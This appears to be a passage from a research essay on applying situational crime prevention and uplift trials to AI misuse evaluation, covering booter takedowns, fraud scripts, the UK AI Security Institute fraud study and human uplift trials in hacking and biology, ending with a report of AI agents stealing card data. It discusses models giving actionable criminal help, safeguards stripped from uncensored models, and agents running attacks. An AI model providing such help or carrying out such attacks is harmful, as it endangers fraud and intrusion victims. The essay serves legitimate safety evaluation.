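Criminologists have been slow to test situational prevention against computer crime. *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes* (Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, 2022) reviewed 352 articles from criminology and computer science. It found that most research used only a few of the 25 situational prevention techniques and rarely explained how they were supposed to reduce opportunities for crime.

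*What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by the Dutch research institute NSCR, applied a stricter standard. It included only studies that measured crime before and after an intervention and compared the result with a control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. Passwords, software updates and spam filters may still be useful, but engineers usually test whether a filter catches spam and seldom whether the spammers then commit less crime.

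### Warning banners for intruders

A warning banner is a short on-screen message that tells an intruder, for instance, that the system is under surveillance or that unauthorised access is illegal. Researchers test banners with honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. The honeypot randomly shows each intruder a warning, a neutral message or nothing.

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues reported two experiments, one with 86 decoy computers and one with 502. They found that a warning banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or break in less often. For repeated break-ins, the banner shortened visits less on computers with a fast connection. Those computers are more useful to an attacker, so intruders may have tolerated more risk to use them.

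A follow-up, *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015), tested whether a surveillance message changed how actively intruders used the computer, measured by the commands they typed. Across all the hacking experiments that NSCR reviewed, banners had mixed effects on the number of break-ins, repeat visits and commands, but more consistently reduced the time intruders spent on the computer.

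The benefit of a shorter visit depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder sending spam gets less done in ten minutes than in an hour, but ten minutes is plenty of time to copy a password file. According to START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, Maimon thought the result would apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which tend to attract more sophisticated hackers.

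### Police action against attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month, to people with little technical skill. Customers have used them to disconnect opponents from online games and to disrupt school exams.

Researchers can count these attacks unusually well. Many booters send their traffic through other people's badly configured computers, so researchers set up decoys that attackers mistake for such machines. Booters also advertise running totals of their attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of data to examine how attacks changed after police action, comparing weekly attacks with the number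 expected from the existing trend and the time of year.

| Action | Estimated fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The site HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
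| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

The longest-lasting effect came from a place manager, the owner of HackForums, who closed the site's booter section after a telephone call with an FBI agent. The site had been a popular meeting place for buyers and sellers. Collier and colleagues also cite the payment company PayPal, which closed accounts linked to booters. Only 11% of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, though vDOS probably still made a profit.

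The estimates for 2016 to 2018 are less certain than their precision suggests. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the expected number, then matched these to known events. The news reported many arrests, sentences and takedowns in those years, so some matches could be coincidences. Collier and colleagues also found that court cases had no consistent effect. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, which they attributed to revenge on the Dutch police.

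From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show a warning to British users who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. British attacks began to rise again soon after the adverts ended. Similar adverts in other European countries later had mixed results.

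Vu and colleagues had better data on what the sellers did. Of the 48 booters that lost their addresses in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized the following May returned, typically in less than two days. Many kept the name and changed only the ending, for example from example.com to example.net. Their customers were slower to follow, and the new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

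The number of attacks recovered anyway. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites had visited more than one of them, which suggests that many customers already knew of an alternative. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures, and new booters opened.

Even the six-week drop may be partly seasonal. The police acted just before Christmas, and in two of the four datasets attacks had also fallen the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

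Car thieves took about ten years to defeat the immobiliser, while many booter owners got around a seizure in a day. This is mostly because defeating an immobiliser took technical knowledge and preparation, whereas a booter's owner only had to buy a new web address. Somebody who loses an account with an AI company is probably closer to the booter owner's position, at least if another company offers a similar model.

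### Card fraud after chip cards

Britain's change to chip cards is the best-known case of crime moving online. Thieves could easily copy the magnetic stripe on an old card. Between 2004 and 2006, British shops moved to cards with a chip, which is much harder to copy, and asked customers for a PIN instead of a signature. Losses from fraud in British shops fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2007, according to APACS, then the banks' payments association. Losses from purchases by internet, telephone and post, where the chip and PIN gave no protection, rose from about £150 million in 2004 to nearly £330 million in 2008.

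Some of this increase was surely displacement from the shop counter to the web. But people were also buying far more online by 2008, so online fraud would have increased without the chip. National totals can't distinguish thieves who switched from those who started online.

The measured effect of chip cards depends on which kinds of fraud are counted. Total British card losses fell at first, but by 2008 they were higher than in 2004. Someone who counted only fraud in shops would have judged the cards a great success. An AI evaluator who tests only one method of fraud can make the same mistake.

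### Yar's objection

Evidence from car parks can inform tests of online crime only if the theory works online. In *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005), the criminologist Majid Yar argued that part of it doesn't, because it relies on daily routines that bring offenders and targets together at particular places and times, as when fights break out at closing time. On the internet, every target is about equally near, people are online at all hours, and a website can disappear or change its address overnight. Without such patterns, the theory can't predict where and when crime will concentrate.

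Yar rejected only part of the theory. Offenders, targets and guardians all exist online, and Yar thought that much of what criminologists had written about them still applied. Yar's objection was to the theory's account of how they meet.

Eleven years later, in *Applying Routine Activity Theory to Cybercrime* (2016), Rutger Leukfeldt and Yar tested how much of the theory still holds when offender and target don't physically meet. They used a survey that asked 9,161 people in the Netherlands about several kinds of online crime. If the theory's other elements matter online, people who are more visible, easier to reach or worse protected should report being victims more often.

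The results were mixed. People who were more visible online reported more crime. Accessibility and people's own caution mattered for only some offences. The value of the target and technical protection, such as antivirus software, had almost no effect.

That is a partial answer to Yar's objection. The weak effect of value makes sense for attacks sent to millions of people at once, because the sender does not know or care who is rich. The weak effect of antivirus software is harder to interpret because some people install it only after an infection, so a survey at a single point in time can make it look ineffective even if it works. Ahmad and Thurasamy (2022) later reviewed studies of online victims and noted inconsistent findings on whether the theory applies.

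Another response is to redefine the meeting place. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposes the "cyberplace", defined by its location, state and function. A firm's payroll server, for example, has an address, may be missing a security update, and is used to pay staff. Researchers could then ask which kinds of cyberplace attract the most crime, as they already do with car parks and bars. The paper offers this as a direction for research and does not show that it predicts crime.

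Yar's objection is less of a problem for an AI test than for crime statistics, because the evaluator builds the target and can record exactly when the fake invoice reaches the clerk's inbox, how long it stays there and who sees it. The objection still applies when the evaluator estimates how often such contacts happen outside the test.

### Using this evidence in AI tests

The honeypot experiments are the closest model for an AI evaluation. Real intruders attacked imitation computers, and some of them, chosen at random, saw a warning. An evaluator who compares imitation firms with and without a telephone check should also choose at random which firms get the check. Random assignment avoids a problem with studying cameras, which councils tend to put where crime is already high.

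The banner results are a good reason to record several outcomes. Maimon and colleagues would have reported a failure if they had counted only break-ins, and a success if they had measured only time. For the invoice fraud, a test could record how many clerks reply, how many pay, how much money leaves the account and how much the firm recovers. A telephone check might prevent most of the losses without changing the number of replies.

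Tests should also continue after the first attempt fails. An assessment of the December 2022 seizures made in mid-January would have been much too optimistic. An AI test could give the offender a budget and a choice of firms and methods, to show whether a blocked fraudster gives up or moves to a firm that doesn't telephone. Estimating the remaining harm from such results takes a separate calculation.

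Evaluators can't apply the numbers from this research to AI misuse. The 13% average for cameras doesn't show how much crime an automated monitor at an AI company would prevent. Even among human offenders, the online findings come mostly from the less skilled. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found that many studies relied on students or young people who described their own minor offences. In one survey, researchers contacted 59,009 booter account holders and got at least partial answers from 821. When respondents rated their own skill from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 10, followed by 1.

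The gap is wider for AI agents because nearly all this research concerns people. A warning works on a person who fears arrest. An agent does not face prison, so if a warning changes its behaviour, the cause may be its training or instructions. Only tests on agents can establish whether that is the case. Measures that rely on tedium may also be much less effective against agents. A form that takes 20 minutes to complete will put off many human fraudsters, but one person could have a hundred agents fill it in at the same time.

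Physical and technical barriers should carry over better to AI agents, because they don't depend on what the offender feels. An immobiliser stops a calm thief as well as a nervous one, and a bank that holds a payment for two days gives the firm the same time to recall it whether a person or an AI agent sent the fraudulent invoice.

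## Choosing the harm and writing it out as steps

Before varying the offender, target and guardian, an evaluator needs a harm for which they can name all three. Fraud, computer intrusion and extortion meet this condition easily. In a ransomware attack, for example, a gang locks a company's files and demands money to unlock them. The gang is the offender, the files are the target, and the staff who watch the network for intruders are the guardians. Backups make the files less rewarding to lock, but they aren't guardians because they don't detect or interrupt the attack.

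The theory fits other harms less well, including some that worry AI companies and governments most.

### Terrorism and mass-casualty weapons

Criminologists have argued for twenty years about whether changing opportunities can prevent terrorism. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman argued that it can in their 2006 book, *Outsmarting the Terrorists*. In *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (2007), they wrote that there is "no fundamental difference between crime and terrorism".

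Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2019), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, summarise the argument that terrorists, like other criminals, plan, rely on networks of associates and take advantage of opportunities. In this view, killing or imprisoning terrorists has limited effect because there will nearly always be more people with a grievance, so governments should also make attacks harder to carry out. Clarke and Newman divide the opportunity for an attack into targets, weapons, tools and the conditions that make an attack easier. An AI model would count as a tool.

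Clarke and Newman argue that governments don't need to protect every possible target, which none could afford, because terrorists find some targets much more attractive than others. Clarke and Newman rate targets on whether they are exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate, destructible, occupied, near and easy (EVIL DONE). A famous railway station at rush hour scores higher than a warehouse on the edge of town.

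By 2016, other researchers had produced more than 60 works on the idea. Freilich and colleagues found much support for it in these works, but the studies varied too much to calculate an average effect, and gaps in the data made EVIL DONE hard to test fully.

Critics think the comparison with ordinary crime leaves out too much, because grievance matters more in terrorism and the planning can take far longer. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, has often said that the planning went back to the mid-1990s. *An economy of choice?* (Fussey, 2011) reconsidered how well crime prevention based on rational choice applies to terrorism. But CREST's *Terrorist decision making* reports a study of more than 80 terrorist autobiographies, which found that terrorists weigh security and risk continuously and rationally. This gives Clarke and Newman some support, although memoir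 writers may remember their decisions as more calculated than they were.

Even a terrorist who weighs the risks may be willing to die, so physical barriers are likely to work better than the threat of arrest.

Biological weapons pose a further problem because there are very few cases to learn from. In a chapter of Freilich and Newman's *Reducing Terrorism through Situational Crime Prevention*, William Clark wrote that there had never been a verified death from bioterrorism. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 seem to contradict this, but such attacks are rare. Clark proposed studying the terrorists' abilities and weapons as well as their targets.

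For these weapons, an evaluator can still write the attack out as steps and test whether a model helps with the hardest ones. But a handful of cases is too few to estimate how often a guardian stops an attempt, so evaluators shouldn't turn the results into an expected number of attacks. They have to rely mostly on capability tests.

### Spies, and harms without a single victim

State espionage fits better than terrorism does, because spies break into computers in much the same way as criminals do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Hacking groups from over 20 countries had asked Google's Gemini models for help with tasks such as researching defence organisations and finding sensitive documents in stolen data.

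Spies usually have no handler to restrain them, because the government that could do so employs them. They also have salaries and plenty of time, so it is especially important that a test continues after their first method fails.

Some harms have no single victim. In another chapter of Freilich and Newman's book, Roberta Belli and Joshua Freilich applied situational prevention to Americans on the far right who refuse to pay tax as a protest. The offence is a failure to act, and the public as a whole bears the loss. Belli and Freilich still studied how the refusers made their decisions and suggested eight techniques for discouraging them.

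Political disinformation is harder still, because if a million people each read one false post, it is difficult to say when the offence took place or who should have been guarding whom. An evaluator could choose a step that has a definite target, such as opening thousands of false accounts on a social platform. The platform is then the place manager, and the test can count how many accounts survive, though it would not measure the damage to public debate.

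### Crime scripts

Situational prevention deals with one specific crime at a time, so "fraud" is too broad a category to test. Derek Cornish offered a way to be more specific in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), which borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. In the standard example, people going to a restaurant know without thinking about it that they go in, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave.

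A crime script describes an offence in the same way, from preparation to aftermath. Cornish proposed a general sequence of scenes that an analyst can fill in for any crime. The table fills in the scenes for the invoice fraud and adds one way each can go wrong.

| Scene | What happens in the invoice fraud | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The fraudster learns who supplies the firm and gets a bank account to receive the money | The bank refuses to open the account |
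| Entry | The first e-mail reaches the clerk | A spam filter removes it |
| Right conditions | A real invoice is due | The firm has just paid |
| Lead-up | The fraudster sends the new bank details and answers questions | The clerk telephones the real supplier |
| Main action | The clerk pays | The firm's bank holds the payment |
| Aftermath | The fraudster moves the money on | The receiving bank freezes the account |

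Starting from a general sequence makes gaps obvious. Cornish observed that the police tend to know most about the parts of a crime that help them detect it. In car theft, they paid more attention to how thieves disguise stolen cars than to how the cars are stolen. AI evaluators may have a similar bias towards steps that consist of writing text or code, since those are the easiest to test.

The script also has to match the offender's purpose. Someone who steals a car to race it and someone who steals one to sell abroad may take it in much the same way, but only the seller needs false papers and a buyer.

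Crime scripts have weaknesses as a scientific method. Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot (2024), in *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting*, compared published scripts for computer crime and found little agreement on how to write one. Cornish had suggested nine categories of activity, but some researchers used only three. Few explained their procedure well enough for others to repeat it. Madarie and colleagues quote an earlier complaint that confidence in a script rests "almost entirely" on the credibility of the person who wrote it. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, also found the concept's foundations in cognitive science unclear and too narrow. As a precaution, two analysts could write the script separately and compare their versions before anybody designs a test.

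### The ATT&CK catalogue

Computer security specialists break down attacks using ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Lukošiūtė and Swanda based their 100 questions on it. It mainly lists tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals, such as sending a chosen employee an infected attachment. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques. That version also adds an AI-assisted break-in at Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI.

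A crime script describes how a particular attack unfolds, which a catalogue of techniques such as MITRE's ATT&CK doesn't do. Cisco Talos' *Describing attacks with crime script analysis* compares ATT&CK's techniques to building blocks and a crime script to an architect's picture of the finished building. MITRE's Attack Flow format joins techniques into diagrams with branches and loops, but people without technical training can find these daunting. A script is written in ordinary language, so a bank's fraud team or a police officer can point out its mistakes.

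ATT&CK also deals with computers more than with money. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar catalogue for online fraud, concentrating at first on banks. SecurityWeek identifies two of F3's seven tactics as specific to fraud. "Positioning" covers preparations inside an account, such as changing its settings, and "monetization" means turning what was stolen into usable money. Bergeron and colleagues warn that tactics are not phases, and that a fraud need not include all seven.

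An evaluator can write the script first and then label each step with the matching technique from MITRE's catalogue. The labels show whether two teams tested the same thing, which partly answers the complaint that scripts are hard to compare. Going through the catalogue may also turn up a step the evaluator forgot. It won't reveal a method that AI has only just made possible, because MITRE adds techniques after someone has seen them in use.

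### Finding the step that limits the offender

AI could help with almost every line of a script and still make little difference to the number of crimes. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* asks why, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, they don't carry out 2,000. Something must be limiting them, perhaps a step that gets harder the more often they do it, such as finding new victims, or a reaction to the attacks, such as a police crackdown. The institute concludes that AI will greatly increase the number of attacks only if it helps with every limiting step, no such reaction follows, and defenders don't gain as much from AI.

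Suppose a fraudster works 160 hours a month and each false invoice takes eight hours, seven of them for research and writing. That allows 20 attempts. If one in ten succeeds, two firms pay. An AI model then cuts the seven hours to half an hour, so the fraudster can make about 107 attempts and might expect ten or eleven payments. But each payment needs a new bank account, because the bank closes an account once a victim complains. The fraudster can get only five accounts a month, so only five firms pay. The number of successful frauds has grown two and a half times, although the model made the fraudster more than five times as fast.

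Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for limiting steps in real attacks. They chose seven common types to represent attacks in general, including phishing and attacks on unknown software flaws. They then used records of past break-ins and asked experts how much time, effort and knowledge each stage had required. The aim is to test AI on the demanding stages and measure how much it reduces what they require.

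Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 hacking challenges related to the limiting steps to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. They inferred possible savings from the success rates, but did not measure the resources a person would need to do the same work with and without the model. The scores are now dated, but it is still interesting that the model succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection and in about 6% at exploiting software flaws, the skill that evaluators had studied most.

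The step that limits an offender depends on who the offender is. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing abilities that remove a bottleneck, help with the hardest part of the work or allow attacks on a much larger scale. In their example of software developers who attack their own employer, gathering information about the company from outside isn't critical because the developers already know the company. It might be the hardest part for a stranger.

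*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) connects this kind of analysis directly to routine activity theory. It lists the resources an attacker needs at each stage and what they cost. The method is most accurate for one specific attack and less useful where the attacker has many ways in, which is another reason to keep the script narrow.

Removing a limiting step can also change whom criminals attack. Cisco Talos describes an e-mail, apparently from a colleague, that asked the treasurer of a small sports club for an urgent payment. Criminals used to aim this fraud mainly at larger businesses, because the research took too long to be worth a small sum. If AI does the research, a club with a few thousand pounds becomes a suitable target. An evaluator who tested only large firms, with finance departments and payment controls, would miss this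 change.

### The UK fraud study

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, which follows frauds through six stages: planning, gathering information, falsifying identities or documents, dealing with the victim, evading detection and scaling up. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts to define these stages.

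They applied the stages to romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each fraud had three offender profiles: a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised group. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts, two for each stage. Only some conversations stated the criminal purpose openly. With 14 models in various settings, this came to 1,674 conversations and 20,088 evaluations, and the researchers ran each one five times.

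Another AI model graded every response from 1 to 6. On the scale for actionability, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information and 4 is material that a criminal could use immediately. On a second scale, the model compared the information in the response with what a web search would provide.

Overall, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 on actionability, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. The study included two "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models further trained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of these models' responses scored 4 or more.

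The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* goes too far in concluding that safety training, not capability, determines the risk of misuse. A refusal scores 1 however capable the model is, so the scores combine the offender's means with the handler's willingness to help. The uncensored models were also fairly small, and the study did not test a leading model without its safeguards. If Mai and colleagues divided the conversations evenly, the two uncensored models had about 6% of them and produced only about a quarter of the responses that scored 4 or more. The rest came from models whose safeguards nobody had deliberately removed.

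Mai and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of the test affected the grades. The span in the table is the gap between a feature's highest and lowest estimated effects, for example between the most and least helpful model. The estimates come from a logistic regression, so a span of 0.35 means that the odds of a higher grade were about 1.4 times as great at the high end as at the low end.

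| What varied | Span for actionability | Approximate ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.82 | 124 |
| Framing of the request | 2.86 | 17 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 7 |
| Offender profile | 0.35 | 1.4 |

The study in the last row shows that describing a different offender to a model barely changes its answers, but evaluators can't conclude from this that the offender doesn't matter. The profile was only text in a prompt, and no beginner or expert took part. In practice an expert asks better questions, notices when an answer is wrong and tries something else after a refusal, none of which could happen with fixed prompts. A model that refuses everybody also gets the same grade for the beginner and the expert. To learn how much real offenders differ, evaluators need uplift trials with people.

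The comparison between rows is rough for another reason. Fourteen models, two of them uncensored, have more room to differ than three profiles do.

Most of the study's other limits affect how reassuring its low scores are. It covered only text, although criminals also use AI to imitate faces and voices. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers used only simple methods of getting around safeguards. They had no group using an ordinary search engine, so experts judged what a search would have found. The grading model agreed with human experts on actionability somewhat less than the experts agreed with one another. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes plans to test AI agents as well as images, audio and video.

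The published analysis doesn't compare the six stages, which is the main difficulty for somebody looking for the limiting step. A model that helps only with planning could get the same average as one that helps only with evasion. There is also no stage for moving the stolen money, so a fraudster who can get only five bank accounts a month might receive excellent answers to all 12 prompts and still be paid only five times that month.

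## Measuring what AI gives a human offender

An uplift trial has to specify the kind of offender it studies, because AI helps some offenders more than others. A model that writes perfect business English helps a fraudster who can't write it more than one who learned to in an accounts job.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes uplift as poorly defined and hard to measure in the abstract, but clearer once researchers describe the offender, motive and resources. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect.

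### Describing the offender

Six features cover most of what an evaluator needs to know about an offender. For the invoice fraud, a profile might be:

- Skill: writes good business e-mails but has never forged a sender's address.
- Money: £500 for software and accounts.
- Time: evenings and weekends for two months.
- Access: none to the firm's systems or records.
- Aim: to steal £20,000 from any firm.
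- Tolerance of risk: will e-mail strangers from abroad but won't open a bank account in their own name.

Changing one feature can change the result. Someone who wants revenge on one particular firm, for example, can't move on to an easier one.

For computer crime, many researchers use an existing scale instead. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined the scale's five levels of "operational capacity" in a report on protecting AI models from theft. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

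| Level | Type of operation | Possible equivalent in invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | A student who tries it once from a free e-mail account |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Somebody who does it alone for a living |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A gang with a supply of bank accounts, or a dishonest clerk |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A state hacking unit that steals to raise money |
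| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | None likely, since such an agency has better uses for its best people |

The top level is roughly equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a single operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, because attackers' money, expertise, staff and access can vary independently. The scale has no level for a rich beginner, and level 3 groups disgruntled employees with terrorists and professional hackers. It also rates only what an operation can do and omits what the offender wants. An evaluator can use the level as a label that other teams will recognise, but should still write out the six features.

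Other schemes divide offenders differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one that sorts them into twelve types, such as criminal and terrorist, and records their role and sophistication separately. Another, designed for biological misuse, rates people on their knowledge of biology and their ability to build or modify AI models.

### Designing an uplift trial

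Evaluators recruit people who match the skill level in the profile. They randomly choose who gets the AI model, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than those who don't. In a small trial, they can pair people with similar experience and randomly give the model to one person in each pair.

The control group needs the ordinary tools an offender would have, such as a search engine, videos and forums. Otherwise the trial measures the benefit of having any help at all. Keeping this group from using AI can be difficult. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI models on participants' laptops and on the network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using them occasionally.

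Participants should attempt a simulated version of the whole offence, from choosing a supplier to getting the money out of the account. Since few people may finish, evaluators should also record how far each one gets. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If the AI alone does as well as people who use it, the offender's own skill hardly matters.

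Suppose 16 of 40 people with an AI model persuade an imitation clerk to pay, compared with 10 of 40 who have a search engine. The uplift is 40% minus 25%, or 15 percentage points. Chance could have produced some of this, and the standard error shows roughly how much:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.103

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, about 20 points here, so it runs from −5 to 35 points. If evaluators repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true uplift. The model might slightly hinder fraudsters or more than double their success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be 6 to 24 points, which excludes zero. An evaluator who reported "no significant uplift" from the smaller trial would be correct, but many readers would conclude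 that the model was harmless.

The choice of participants can hide an effect just as easily. In this invented example, AI makes a large difference only to people with some experience:

| Participants | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Some experience | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Experts | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

A trial with only experts or only beginners would show almost no benefit from AI, because the experts succeed and nearly all the beginners fail with or without it. Beginners might gain the most on an easier fraud, and experts on a harder one. Evaluators should therefore test at least two skill levels and pilot the task to make sure that some people in each group succeed and some fail.

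### Trials of computer crime

"Script kiddies" are unskilled attackers who rely mostly on tools other people wrote. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight tasks a script kiddie might realistically try and divided each into steps. When they asked ten AI models for help one step at a time, the models rarely refused, although the same models recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation.

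In the human part of the study, 38 beginners made 101 attempts. Those who had code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. In a second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, a random participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval was 46% to 72%, so this result was not statistically significant.

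Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained the most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help. Getting one step further may also be worth nothing to a criminal, as when a fraudster gets a reply from the clerk but no payment.

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial that scored complete attacks. They tested 157 people, some novices and others with a technical background, for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed any of three attack exercises, and almost nobody finished the harder ones.

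On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The novices benefited most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills or enough encouragement to carry on.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. A criminal with an uncensored open-weight model would not lose time to refusals, although the model might be worse.

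AI can help skilled people more than beginners. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Nobody assigned the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways. The result is still plausible, because a beginner may not notice when an agent has made a mistake.

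The largest difference in these cyber trials came from giving an agent to experienced people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience, gave one of each pair a coding agent, and had everyone attack an identical practice network for eight hours. Of the 20 testers with the agent, 13 got into the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Despite the small sample, a rough confidence interval that ignores the pairing excludes zero, running from about 20 to 70 points.

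Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself. It scored 76 points for the weaknesses it found, while people averaged 66 with the agent and 27 without it. The highest score, 158, went to a participant who had no AI. The agent running alone never reached the internal network. It kept working on one website, while some participants told their agents to drop that site and try another. The agent ran alone only once, so another run might have gone differently.

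Trial results go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the exercises from the 157-person trial to a coding agent that used newer models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Their instructions to the agent required no real knowledge of hacking. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder exercises in eight hours.

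In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length doubled nearly twice between the start of the 157-person trial and its publication in May. A low result from a human trial is good evidence only about the models tested, used as the participants used them.

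### Trials in biology

In biology, AI has helped beginners much more with written and computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer exercises, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

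Hong and colleagues ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS describes. The participants had little laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a lesson in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus.

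Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Because so few people finished, the main measure could show very little about AI's effect.

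In the more detailed records, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned this analysis only after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

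### One operator and 27 companies

A chatbot gives an offender advice, while an agent can also do much of the work. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that one operator's agents had helped compromise 27 organisations. The figure comes from Gambit Security, a security company. Its researchers recovered a server the attacker had used and published their account in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026).

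According to Sela, the operator launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". The agents took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and placed card-stealing code on the websites of five. The campaign had begun in July and was still running.

The case shows several ways in which agents can change the offender:

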